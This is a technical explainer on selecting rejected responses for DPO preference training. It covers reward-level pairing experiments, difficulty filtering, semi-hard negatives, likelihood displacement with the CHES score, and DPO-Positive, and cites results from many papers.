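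$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \left(\frac{P(a \succ b \mid x)}{P(b \succ a \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ three times out of four and $\beta = 1$, training triples the odds of $a$ over $b$. This holds whether the pair appears ten times or a thousand, as long as the model can represent the judge's preferences and the data connect all the responses.

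Selection still affects how precisely the model learns from a limited dataset. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the reward gap $\Delta$ is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. This is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and 0.018 when the gap is 4, so the first comparison is about 14 times as informative. However, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives that training converges in fewer steps on pairs with a large gap in both reward and current probability, so the most informative pairs are not necessarily the fastest to train on.

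The protection disappears if the developer chooses the reject after the judge has picked a winner. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the judge picks a winner according to the Plackett-Luce model. Choosing the reject at random from the two losers preserves the true gap of 1 between the best response and the others. Sampling it in proportion to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the loser's true reward, shrinks the learned gap to 0.62, because the best response is more likely to be chosen as the reject whenever it loses. Sampling in proportion to $e^{-r}$ widens the gap to 1.62.

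The methods above, and the usual best-versus-worst pairing, choose the reject after ranking the responses. Many use a reward model that gives each response a fixed score, so the higher-scored response wins every time. The ideal gap between the two responses is then infinite, and the choice of rejects affects which gaps have grown most when training stops. To get hard pairs without changing the target, a developer could select two responses by likelihood or similarity, ask a judge to compare them, and keep the result whichever one wins.

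## Deciding how hard the rejected responses should be

Most methods for finding hard rejects let the developer choose how hard the rejects are. In experiments that vary only this difficulty, the best rejects are usually clearly worse than the chosen response but not the worst available. Harder rejects can also work, but only if the labels are reliable and the model is capable enough to learn from them.

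### Twenty-one pairings of reward levels

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues first showed that best-versus-worst pairing eventually gets worse as the developer samples more responses. They tested it on the 805 open-ended questions in AlpacaEval 2, using a win rate that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% when they built its pairs from 5 responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

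To find out why, they sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. They kept seven responses per prompt: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They made a dataset from each of the 21 pairs of these levels, with the higher-scoring response as the chosen one. They then trained four starting models on each dataset, which produced 84 models.

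For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen responses at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with rejects at $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a win rate of 48.2%. With rejects at $\mu + \sigma$, much closer to the chosen response, it was 34.6%. Pairing the highest response with the lowest gave 43.1%, compared with 48.1% when the reject was at $\mu - 2\sigma$. A smaller set of runs with 400 responses per prompt shows the whole pattern:

| Reject | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: at $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
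|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 | |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, but when the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, any rejected response between there and the mean works about equally well. With 805 questions, the standard error of a plain win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so the differences within this range could be chance. The drops on either side of the range are too large to be chance. Even the worst pairing improved on the original model, which scored 23.8%.

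The tilt formula from the previous section explains the drop for close rejects. If scores are normally distributed, tilting a distribution by $e^{\alpha s}$ raises its average score by $\alpha\sigma^2$, so we can treat chosen responses at $\mu + 2\sigma$ as a tilt of $2/\sigma$. Subtracting the rejects' tilt leaves a net tilt towards better responses of $1/\sigma$ for rejects at $\mu + \sigma$ and $4/\sigma$ for rejects at $\mu - 2\sigma$. This is only a rough guide, because each level is a narrow band of scores, not a tilted distribution.

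The formula also wrongly predicts that the lowest-scoring reject works best. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the highest-versus-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss but gave a worse model. They add that the loss flattens out when the reward gap is large, but the loss depends only on implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair, and not on the reward model's scores. Another possible explanation is that the worst of 200 responses has some rare defect, such as breaking off halfway, which the model would hardly ever produce anyway. Each starting model was also trained with one learning rate and one $\beta$ for all pairings, so the extreme pairs might have worked better with gentler training.

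### The lowest of five as a shortcut

Sampling hundreds of responses takes a lot of compute, so Xiao and colleagues suggest approximating $\mu - 2\sigma$ by using the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. If scores are normally distributed, though, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and falls below $\mu - 2\sigma$ just 11% of the time. Their appendix approximates the lowest of $n$ responses as $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which gives 1.8 standard deviations below the mean for five. That approximation is meant for large $n$, and even for 200 responses it gives 3.3, when the true average is about 2.7.

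The shortcut still works because the rejected response's score doesn't need to be precise. The lowest-scoring of five responses falls between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and the mean about 86% of the time, and performance in the table varies little within that range. A randomly chosen reject would fall there less often, and about 16% of the time it would score above $\mu + \sigma$, where performance drops.

With the reject chosen this way, Xiao and colleagues took the chosen response from larger and larger pools, up to 200. All four models improved, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The chosen response probably accounts for most of this improvement. Training on best-versus-worst pairs from five responses gave a score of 45.2%, while pairing a reject of about the same quality, at $\mu - \sigma$, with the best of 400 gave 48.3%.

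### How much the chosen response matters

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that performance changed little when they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. Performance rose consistently when they kept the rejected responses fixed and improved the chosen ones. It also rose when they improved both and kept the quality gap constant.

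The reward-level experiments support this in the middle of the range but not at the ends. With the chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$, moving the reject from $\mu - 2\sigma$ up to $\mu + \sigma$ lowers performance by more than 15 points. A developer can therefore treat reject quality as secondary only after excluding the very worst rejects and those that score close to the chosen response.

Pan and colleagues' theoretical argument has a similar limit. It uses the result that DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If two sets of rejects differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen responses, those answers have a small $p/q$ in both cases, so the trained models are similar. But this assumes that each kind of bad answer is more common among the rejects than among the chosen responses,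 which was not true of the refusals in the earlier bleach example.

Pan and colleagues also analyze a simplified form of online training, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model supplies new rejects. They show that this is essentially supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. The reason is easiest to see at the start, when every pair has the same weight. The average push from the rejects is then proportional to

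$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

because the probabilities must always sum to one. Pushing down each response in proportion to how often the model gives it cancels out on average.

Rejected responses do help in practice. In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, to answer questions about several images at once. Its average score was 43.7 before training, 46.9 after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, and 49.0 after DPO on the same data with the rejected responses included. The chosen responses account for about three fifths of the gain, which fits Pan and colleagues' view that they matter more than the rejected ones.

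Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a reason good chosen responses are hard to replace. In their analysis, a training step makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts. The change is proportional to that difference and to how often the response appears in the data, so a response that never appears gets no direct update. If none of the sampled answers to the bleach question mentions rinsing the surface, no choice of rejected response will directly teach the model to mention it, although similar text in other answers might do so indirectly.

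### Pairs that models learn late

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by the DPO loss of models that were not trained on it. They split the data in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute its loss on each pair in the other half. They do this for three random splits, training six models in total, and average each pair's three losses to get its validation loss. A loss above $\log 2$, or about 0.69, means that a model trained on the other half ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

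This measure takes less compute than finding the training step at which a model learns to separate a pair permanently, and can substitute for it. The 300 test pairs were learned in much the same order across ten runs on each of four models, and the learning step had a correlation of at least 0.92 with validation loss. Reward margins and response lengths, by contrast, overlapped heavily between the easy and difficult pairs.

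Gao and colleagues then trained four models on pairs sorted from low to high validation loss, so the most difficult came last. Performance rose at first, then fell when training reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, including those pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into each batch did not prevent the fall. Swapping the labels on the most difficult 40% did not prevent it either, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to be the cause.

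Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. For Qwen2.5 models trained on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs for each size. Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs are too hard for the smaller models to learn.

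Difficulty here is a property of the whole pair, so the result only partly concerns rejected responses. One pair of middling difficulty asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and a different rejected response would not make a small model better at adding. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in the voice of an excitable, giggling child and the chosen one is concise. In some of the most difficult pairs, the childish response is chosen and the concise one is rejected, so the label contradicts the preference in most of the data.

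Removing pairs like these helps if they are errors, but validation loss would also flag correct preferences that are uncommon. Suppose the preferred answer is detailed in nearly all the data but is a brief refusal for a few safety prompts. A model trained on the other half of the data might rank those few pairs incorrectly, and the filter would delete them. Filtering also lowered math scores. Mistral 7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K after training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping the easiest 60% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format.

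### Prompt difficulty and model ability

Prompts can also be too hard. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, call a prompt difficult if ten responses sampled from the model get a low average reward. They built best-versus-worst pairs from five responses per prompt, and compared the most difficult quarter of UltraFeedback with the same number of easier prompts. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

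| Starting model | Before training | Most difficult quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The gap nearly disappears for the strongest model. For Tulu, training on only the easiest 30% of prompts gave 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full dataset and 33.5% for a random 30%.

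One of their experiments conflicts with the claim that the chosen response matters most. For the most difficult prompts, they took the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which should have been better than Tulu's own. One run scored 34.4%, no better than the full dataset, and another scored 26.1% with noticeably longer answers. The source of the responses probably explains this, since DPO may have picked up the Llama model's style, including its length. Better chosen responses are safer to use when they come from the model being trained, though picking the best of 20 of Tulu's own responses for these prompts did not help either.

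For a stronger model, rejects can also be too easy. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained three models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The chosen response was the correct answer and the reject was one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO with random wrong options |
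|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |

DPO beat supervised fine-tuning only for Llama, the model that started out weakest. Tanna and Jindal suggest that a model that already knows a lot of medicine learns little from an arbitrary wrong option and would learn more from a near miss, such as warfarin when the answer is heparin. They did not train on near misses, so their results cannot confirm this. Each DPO figure comes from a single run, and even Llama did slightly worse with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning on a measure that gives partial credit.

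### Semi-hard negatives in metric learning

Metric learning, the branch of contrastive learning that trains distances between examples, arrived at a similar compromise years earlier. Its triplet loss compares an anchor's distance $d$ to the positive with its distance to one negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(x,y^+) - d(x,y^-) + m\big)$$

A negative that is farther away than the positive by more than the margin $m$ adds nothing to the loss. A hard negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is. Semi-hard negatives lie in between, farther away than the positive but by less than $m$:

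$$d(x,y^+) < d(x,y^-) < d(x,y^+) + m$$

FaceNet, Google's 2015 face-recognition system, used semi-hard negatives because the hardest ones could make the encoder collapse and map every face to the same point. In the formula, every hard negative gives a loss above $m$, so if training uses only hard negatives, collapsing lowers the loss to exactly $m$.

In DPO, $\log 2$ corresponds to $m$. A model identical to the reference model has a loss of $\log 2$ on every pair, and the loss on a pair rises above that if the model comes to rank it wrongly. If learning from the rest of the data makes the model rank many difficult pairs wrongly, those pairs pull it back towards the reference model. Unlike a loss with a cutoff for easy rejects, DPO only reduces their weight gradually as the implicit margin grows.

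For preference data, a semi-hard reject would be one that the judge scores clearly below the chosen response but that the model has not yet learned to separate from it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, propose a measure along these lines:

$$M_{\text{AP}} = \big|r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big| - \big|r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big|$$

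The first term is the margin from a reward model and the second is the implicit margin. Earlier work had found that large reward-model margins and small implicit margins both helped. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on the 40% of pairs that scored highest by each measure. Training on the pairs selected by their combined measure gave better results than training on those selected by either margin alone or on a random 40%.

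The absolute values protect against mistakes by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher, while the language model favored the right one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, this pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average for scores calculated that way. With them, it scores 0.7, which is below the average of 1.3. But the absolute values would also give a low priority to a pair in which the reward model is right and the language model strongly favors the wrong answer. This would happen if the language model had come to strongly favor the answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar.

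This ranking, like others that use the implicit margin, requires a model already trained on some preference data. The two margins also need comparable scales, because the ranking depends almost entirely on the reward model when $\beta$ is very small and on the implicit margin when $\beta$ is very large.

### Easy-to-hard ordering

Experiments have found little benefit in saving hard pairs for later in training, when the model might be better able to learn from them. Gao and colleagues got similar results from the easiest pairs whether they sorted or shuffled them, so the improvement came from leaving out the difficult ones. Ordering prompts from easy to difficult gave Tulu 33.8%, compared with 34.4% in random order.

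In *S2H-DPO*, whose name stands for simple-to-hard, ordering made results worse. Shukla and colleagues define three levels of task. Level 1 asks about one specified image, level 2 compares specified images, and level 3 makes the model search all of them. The table gives average scores for LLaVA-1.5 when it trained on the harder levels directly and when it trained on level 1 first:

| Harder levels used | Trained directly | Trained on level 1 first |
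|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| Level 3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| Levels 2 and 3 | 46.5 | 45.6 |

Training on all three levels in order gave 45.6, less than the 47.1 from level 1 alone, while mixing all three from the start gave 49.0. Shukla and colleagues think the simple tasks taught the model to look for an image number in the question, and that this habit got in the way when it had to search.

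These experiments order pairs or tasks, and none keeps the prompt and chosen response fixed while the rejected responses get harder. *HPS* does use such a schedule, but it has no comparison that isolates the effect of the order. Ordering rejected responses from easy to hard might still help, but mixing difficulties is simpler and better supported.

### Why some methods gain from hard rejects

MC-PO, described in the previous section, improved on random rejects by favoring hard ones. This result can be reconciled with the reward-level experiments because MC-PO measures difficulty by implicit reward. In its first experiments, the chosen response was the top-ranked of seven, so many of the selected rejects would have been clearly worse in quality despite their high implicit reward, which is close to the semi-hard case.

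*HPS* selects rejected responses by reward score, as the reward-level experiments do, but its results conflict with theirs less than they seem to. Its DPO baseline used the worst of about 100 responses as the rejected one, which Xiao and colleagues found to be a poor choice. Some of *HPS*'s advantage in head-to-head comparisons may have come from avoiding that response.

Label reliability explains another part of the disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the size of an update depends on the difference between how often a response wins and how often the model predicts it will. Before training, the model predicts 50% for every comparison. The difference is 45 points if the chosen response would beat an easy reject 95% of the time, but only 5 points if it would beat a close reject 55% of the time, in which case most of what the model learns from individual labels cancels out.

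In mathematics, an answer key can determine which response is better. A wrong solution always loses, however convincing it looks, so the difference is 50 points even when the reject is very hard by reward score. This may be why Di and colleagues gained from plausible wrong solutions, whereas close rejects did badly on open-ended questions.

A developer can also keep the close pairs and ask for a smaller margin on them. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use data in which annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response. In its simplest form, the loss is

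$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-) - \tau k\big)$$

where $k$ is the strength of the preference and $\tau$ sets how much margin each step of strength requires. With $\tau = 1$ and an implicit margin of 0.8, a slight preference ($k=1$) gets a weight of 0.55 and a strong one ($k=3$) gets 0.90. Ordinary DPO would give both 0.31. Their full method also adjusts for how noisy each prompt's comparisons seem and divides by response length. It raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 16.4% to 21.6%, but that comparison does not show how much the margins contributed.

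The right difficulty also depends on the model's ability. Stronger models tolerate harder data and seem to benefit less from easy rejected responses. The experiments behind this varied whole pairs, prompts and wrong exam options, so they are better evidence for the general trend than for any particular difficulty of rejected responses.

### A rule for a pilot run

A reasonable rule is to start by rejecting the lowest-scoring of five responses, and to move to harder rejected responses only if a second judge still agrees with the labels and the trained model improves.

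To test this, a developer could sample about 20 responses to each of a few thousand prompts, have a judge score them, and use the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one in all three of the following sets. Three sets of rejects would cover the useful range: the lowest-scoring of five random responses, the response nearest the prompt's mean score, and the response nearest one standard deviation above that mean. Before training, a second judge should compare a couple of hundred pairs from each set without seeing the labels. If it often disagrees with the labels in one set, those rejects are too hard for the first judge, regardless of what the model could learn from them.

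The developer would then train the same starting model on each remaining set, with at least two random seeds, and compare the results using a judge that did not score the training data. On a benchmark of 805 questions, a difference of three points between two runs can easily be due to chance. If two sets perform about the same, the easier rejected responses are the safer choice because their labels are more reliable.

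The trained pilot model can also help select the rest of the data by identifying pairs with a clear gap in reward score but a small implicit margin. Dropping the pairs with the highest validation loss is also worth testing, for example the top 20% and the top 40%. Mathematics and safety questions should be scored separately in that test, and someone should read a sample of the dropped pairs to see whether they are errors or uncommon preferences. The best setting may change with a larger model, so the pilot should use the model the developer intends to train.

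## Rejected responses that are nearly the same as the chosen one

If difficulty is measured by similarity, a hard reject can be so close to the chosen response that training against it makes both less likely. Reject C in the bleach example, which lacks only the words "rinse well," is one such reject. How the chosen response's probability changes depends largely on the words the two responses share after the point where they differ.

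### How a near-copy lowers the chosen response

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the DPO margin is one too. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it as

$$r^+ - r^- = \beta\Big[\sum_t a_t^+ - \sum_t a_t^-\Big], \qquad a_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The chosen response and C both begin "No. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs. Use one," and over those words every term in the first sum has an identical term in the second. The terms cancel, so the pair gives no direct push on the shared beginning. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out a cost of this. If the model is unsure of some of those words, DPO does nothing to make them more likely.

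Next, the chosen response has "rinse" where C has "and." Both words follow the same text, so training makes "rinse" more likely and "and" less likely, as intended.

After the point where they differ, both responses end with "and then use the other if you need to," and DPO pushes the probability of these words up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. The model predicts each word from a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. Because that text is nearly the same in both responses, the hidden states are similar, and a change to one prediction carries over to the other. The two pushes do not cancel exactly, because each is proportional to one minus the word's current probability. Suppose the model gives a word in the shared ending a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one. The upward push is then proportional to 0.1 and the downward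 push to 0.4. If both carry over in full, the word becomes less likely in both responses.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed responses that differ in one word in the middle. They assumed that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Under that assumption, a DPO step raises the probability of the chosen word, lowers the probabilities of the words after it, and leaves those of the words before it unchanged. Continuing the example, if the chosen word has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected word 0.5, a step of size one raises the log-probability of the chosen word by about 1.2. It lowers that of each later word by about 0.06 if all the remaining probability is on a single alternative, so the whole chosen response becomes less likely once the shared ending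 is longer than 20 words.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative," training raised the probability of the chosen one. When both continued with "sentiment," training lowered that probability, and when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement," training lowered it more.

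They also derived a condition that applies to any pair. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $C$ be a positive constant that includes the step size. After one small step,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

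The chosen response's log-probability falls if the inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the reject's to be longer. If the cosine between them is 0.9 and the reject's gradient is 1.3 times as long, the chosen response's log-probability falls by $0.17C\|g^+\|^2$ and the reject's by $0.52C\|g^+\|^2$. The margin still grows, so the loss improves. If the reject is an exact copy of the chosen response, their gradients cancel and nothing changes. Similarity alone is not enough to cause harm, but Yuan and colleagues found that the reject's gradient is often longer.

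### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave likelihood displacement its name and asked which responses gain when the chosen one falls. Earlier explanations had blamed long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. This table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts:

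| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No," but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no," but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
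| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure," but also "Maybe," "No" and "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected answers were opposites, the probability of the chosen answer still fell, but the lost probability went to other wordings of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues call this benign. When the two answers meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability went to an answer with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic.

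The explanation lies in the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. Write $W_z$ for the vector of token $z$. Training on a single pair of one-token answers changes the log-probability of any other token by an amount proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for all tokens. The tokens that gain most are those that point in the direction from the reject to the chosen answer. Imagine vectors with two coordinates, and let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1). Moving the hidden state one unit along it raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" where it was and lowers "Never" by 2. If the probabilities were 0.85 for "No," 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never," they become 0.53, 0.46 and 0.004. What "No" and "Never" have in common drops out of the difference, and in this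 case it was the disagreement.

This result seems to conflict with the sentiment test, in which the answers were one word long and the chosen answer's probability rose. Yuan and colleagues' theory for that case assumes that the hidden state is fixed and only the last layer is trained, which always raises the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues let the hidden state change too, as it does in ordinary training. Whether the chosen token's probability falls then depends on which other tokens already have high probability.

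### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues showed that the chosen response falls faster when its hidden states are more similar to the reject's, relative to how similar they are to each other. Each comparison between two positions has a coefficient that depends on the model's prediction errors there. These coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so they set them all to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

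$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. An exact copy of the chosen response scores zero, and a rejected response scores above zero if its sum points in the same direction as the chosen response's sum and has a larger norm. Long rejected responses therefore tend to score high. A length-normalized version avoids this by dividing each sum by the number of tokens in its response.

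Razin and colleagues tested the score by training three models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, taken from five points between the lowest and highest CHES scores. Without exception, sets with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, and the lowest-scoring sets raised it. Computing the scores took one pass over the data and no training.

Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement in the same test. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every set, including those with the most similar wording. Two responses can therefore be too similar for the model without sharing many words. But the test is weak evidence about true near-copies, which are probably rare in UltraFeedback because different models wrote most of its responses. The two-token swaps that ruined training in the MC-PO experiments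 are better evidence about near-copies.

### Training a model to prefer one refusal to another

Razin and colleagues then looked for the catastrophic form in a realistic setting. They tried to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model. If one refused and the other complied, they marked the refusal as preferred. If both refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the preferred response. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

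| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. As in the "No" and "Never" experiment, training against one refusal also made the others less likely and compliant answers more likely. Training only on pairs of refusals was enough to cause the drop. Training only on pairs of compliant answers also caused it, which is less surprising because the chosen response in those pairs was itself unsafe.

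Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores reversed the result, and both models refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more pairs the refusal rate dropped again. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high CHES scores, so the filter mostly left pairs with one of each. A developer who already has refusal labels could select those pairs directly. CHES is more useful when nobody has labeled the relevant property.

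### What later work confirmed and revised

The same effect occurs outside DPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended Razin and colleagues' theorem to GRPO by adding up the similarity between a correct answer and every wrong answer in its group. They measured how much one training step raised the likelihood of the correct answers to each of 47 math questions. Of the ten questions with the smallest gains, six were also among the ten with the highest similarity scores, compared with about two expected by chance. The wrong answers to questions with small gains were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

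*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more severe case in models that learn to answer questions using a search engine. Late in training, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct attempt's. GRPO penalized those searches because the final answer was wrong. The probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next action, and the model eventually produced nonsense. According to the paper's analysis, this happens when the wrong attempts resemble the correct ones and the model assigns them a low probability. The role of low probability matches the earlier calculation, in which the less likely word received the larger push.

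Other work suggests that similarity within a pair is only part of the cause of displacement. Kim and colleagues found that training on one pair changes the probability of related responses in other pairs, so a chosen response can become less likely because of a rejected response to a different prompt. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) predicts displacement whenever the preferences combine many criteria, such as style, helpfulness and safety, because learning them spreads probability over more responses. It predicts the opposite for a simple criterion such as factual correctness. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall in probability to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. *DPO-Shift* (2025) does link displacement to similarity within pairs, and shows that it also affects chosen responses in test data.

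In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that filtering discards useful comparisons. They keep pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model, but do not apply the DPO loss to them. Instead, they try small random changes to the model, check whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update. This rewards moving each response's probability in the desired direction, whereas DPO rewards only a wider gap between the two.

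In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train on only the chosen response when the judge rates the two responses similarly. Compared with ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. They also sorted the other pairs from easy to hard, so the change in loss may not account for the whole difference. Responses with similar ratings do not necessarily have similar text, and when the rejected response is nearly a copy of the chosen one, this approach would discard the comparison that makes the pair useful.

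### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 for datasets in which the two responses differ by only a few edits. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. In terms of the implicit rewards, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0, -r^+)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When $r^+$ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. Take the earlier example in which both responses became less likely, with implicit rewards of −0.2 and −1.0, but the DPO loss still improved. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 1, the adjusted margin is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80, which is worse than before training.

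While the penalty applies, the push on the chosen response is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the push on the rejected response. The chosen response's probability then falls only if $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)\|g^+\|^2$, which is much less likely. The extra push also does not cancel over the beginning that the two responses share, so it supplies the signal that *TAB-PO* found missing. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a summarization dataset, chosen responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under DPO-Positive.

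The penalty depends only on the total log-probability of the chosen response. A model can satisfy it by making the shared words more likely, even if "rinse" stays unlikely, and this also makes the near-copy more likely. DPO-Positive therefore keeps the chosen response as a whole likely but doesn't focus training on the words that differ. Other losses keep the chosen response likely by adding an imitation term or limiting the margin.

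### Why near-copies help in contrastive learning

Robinson and colleagues showed with hard-negative sampling that, in contrastive learning, a negative very similar to the anchor is useful as long as the two don't actually match. The encoder can separate such a negative from the positive only by representing how they differ.

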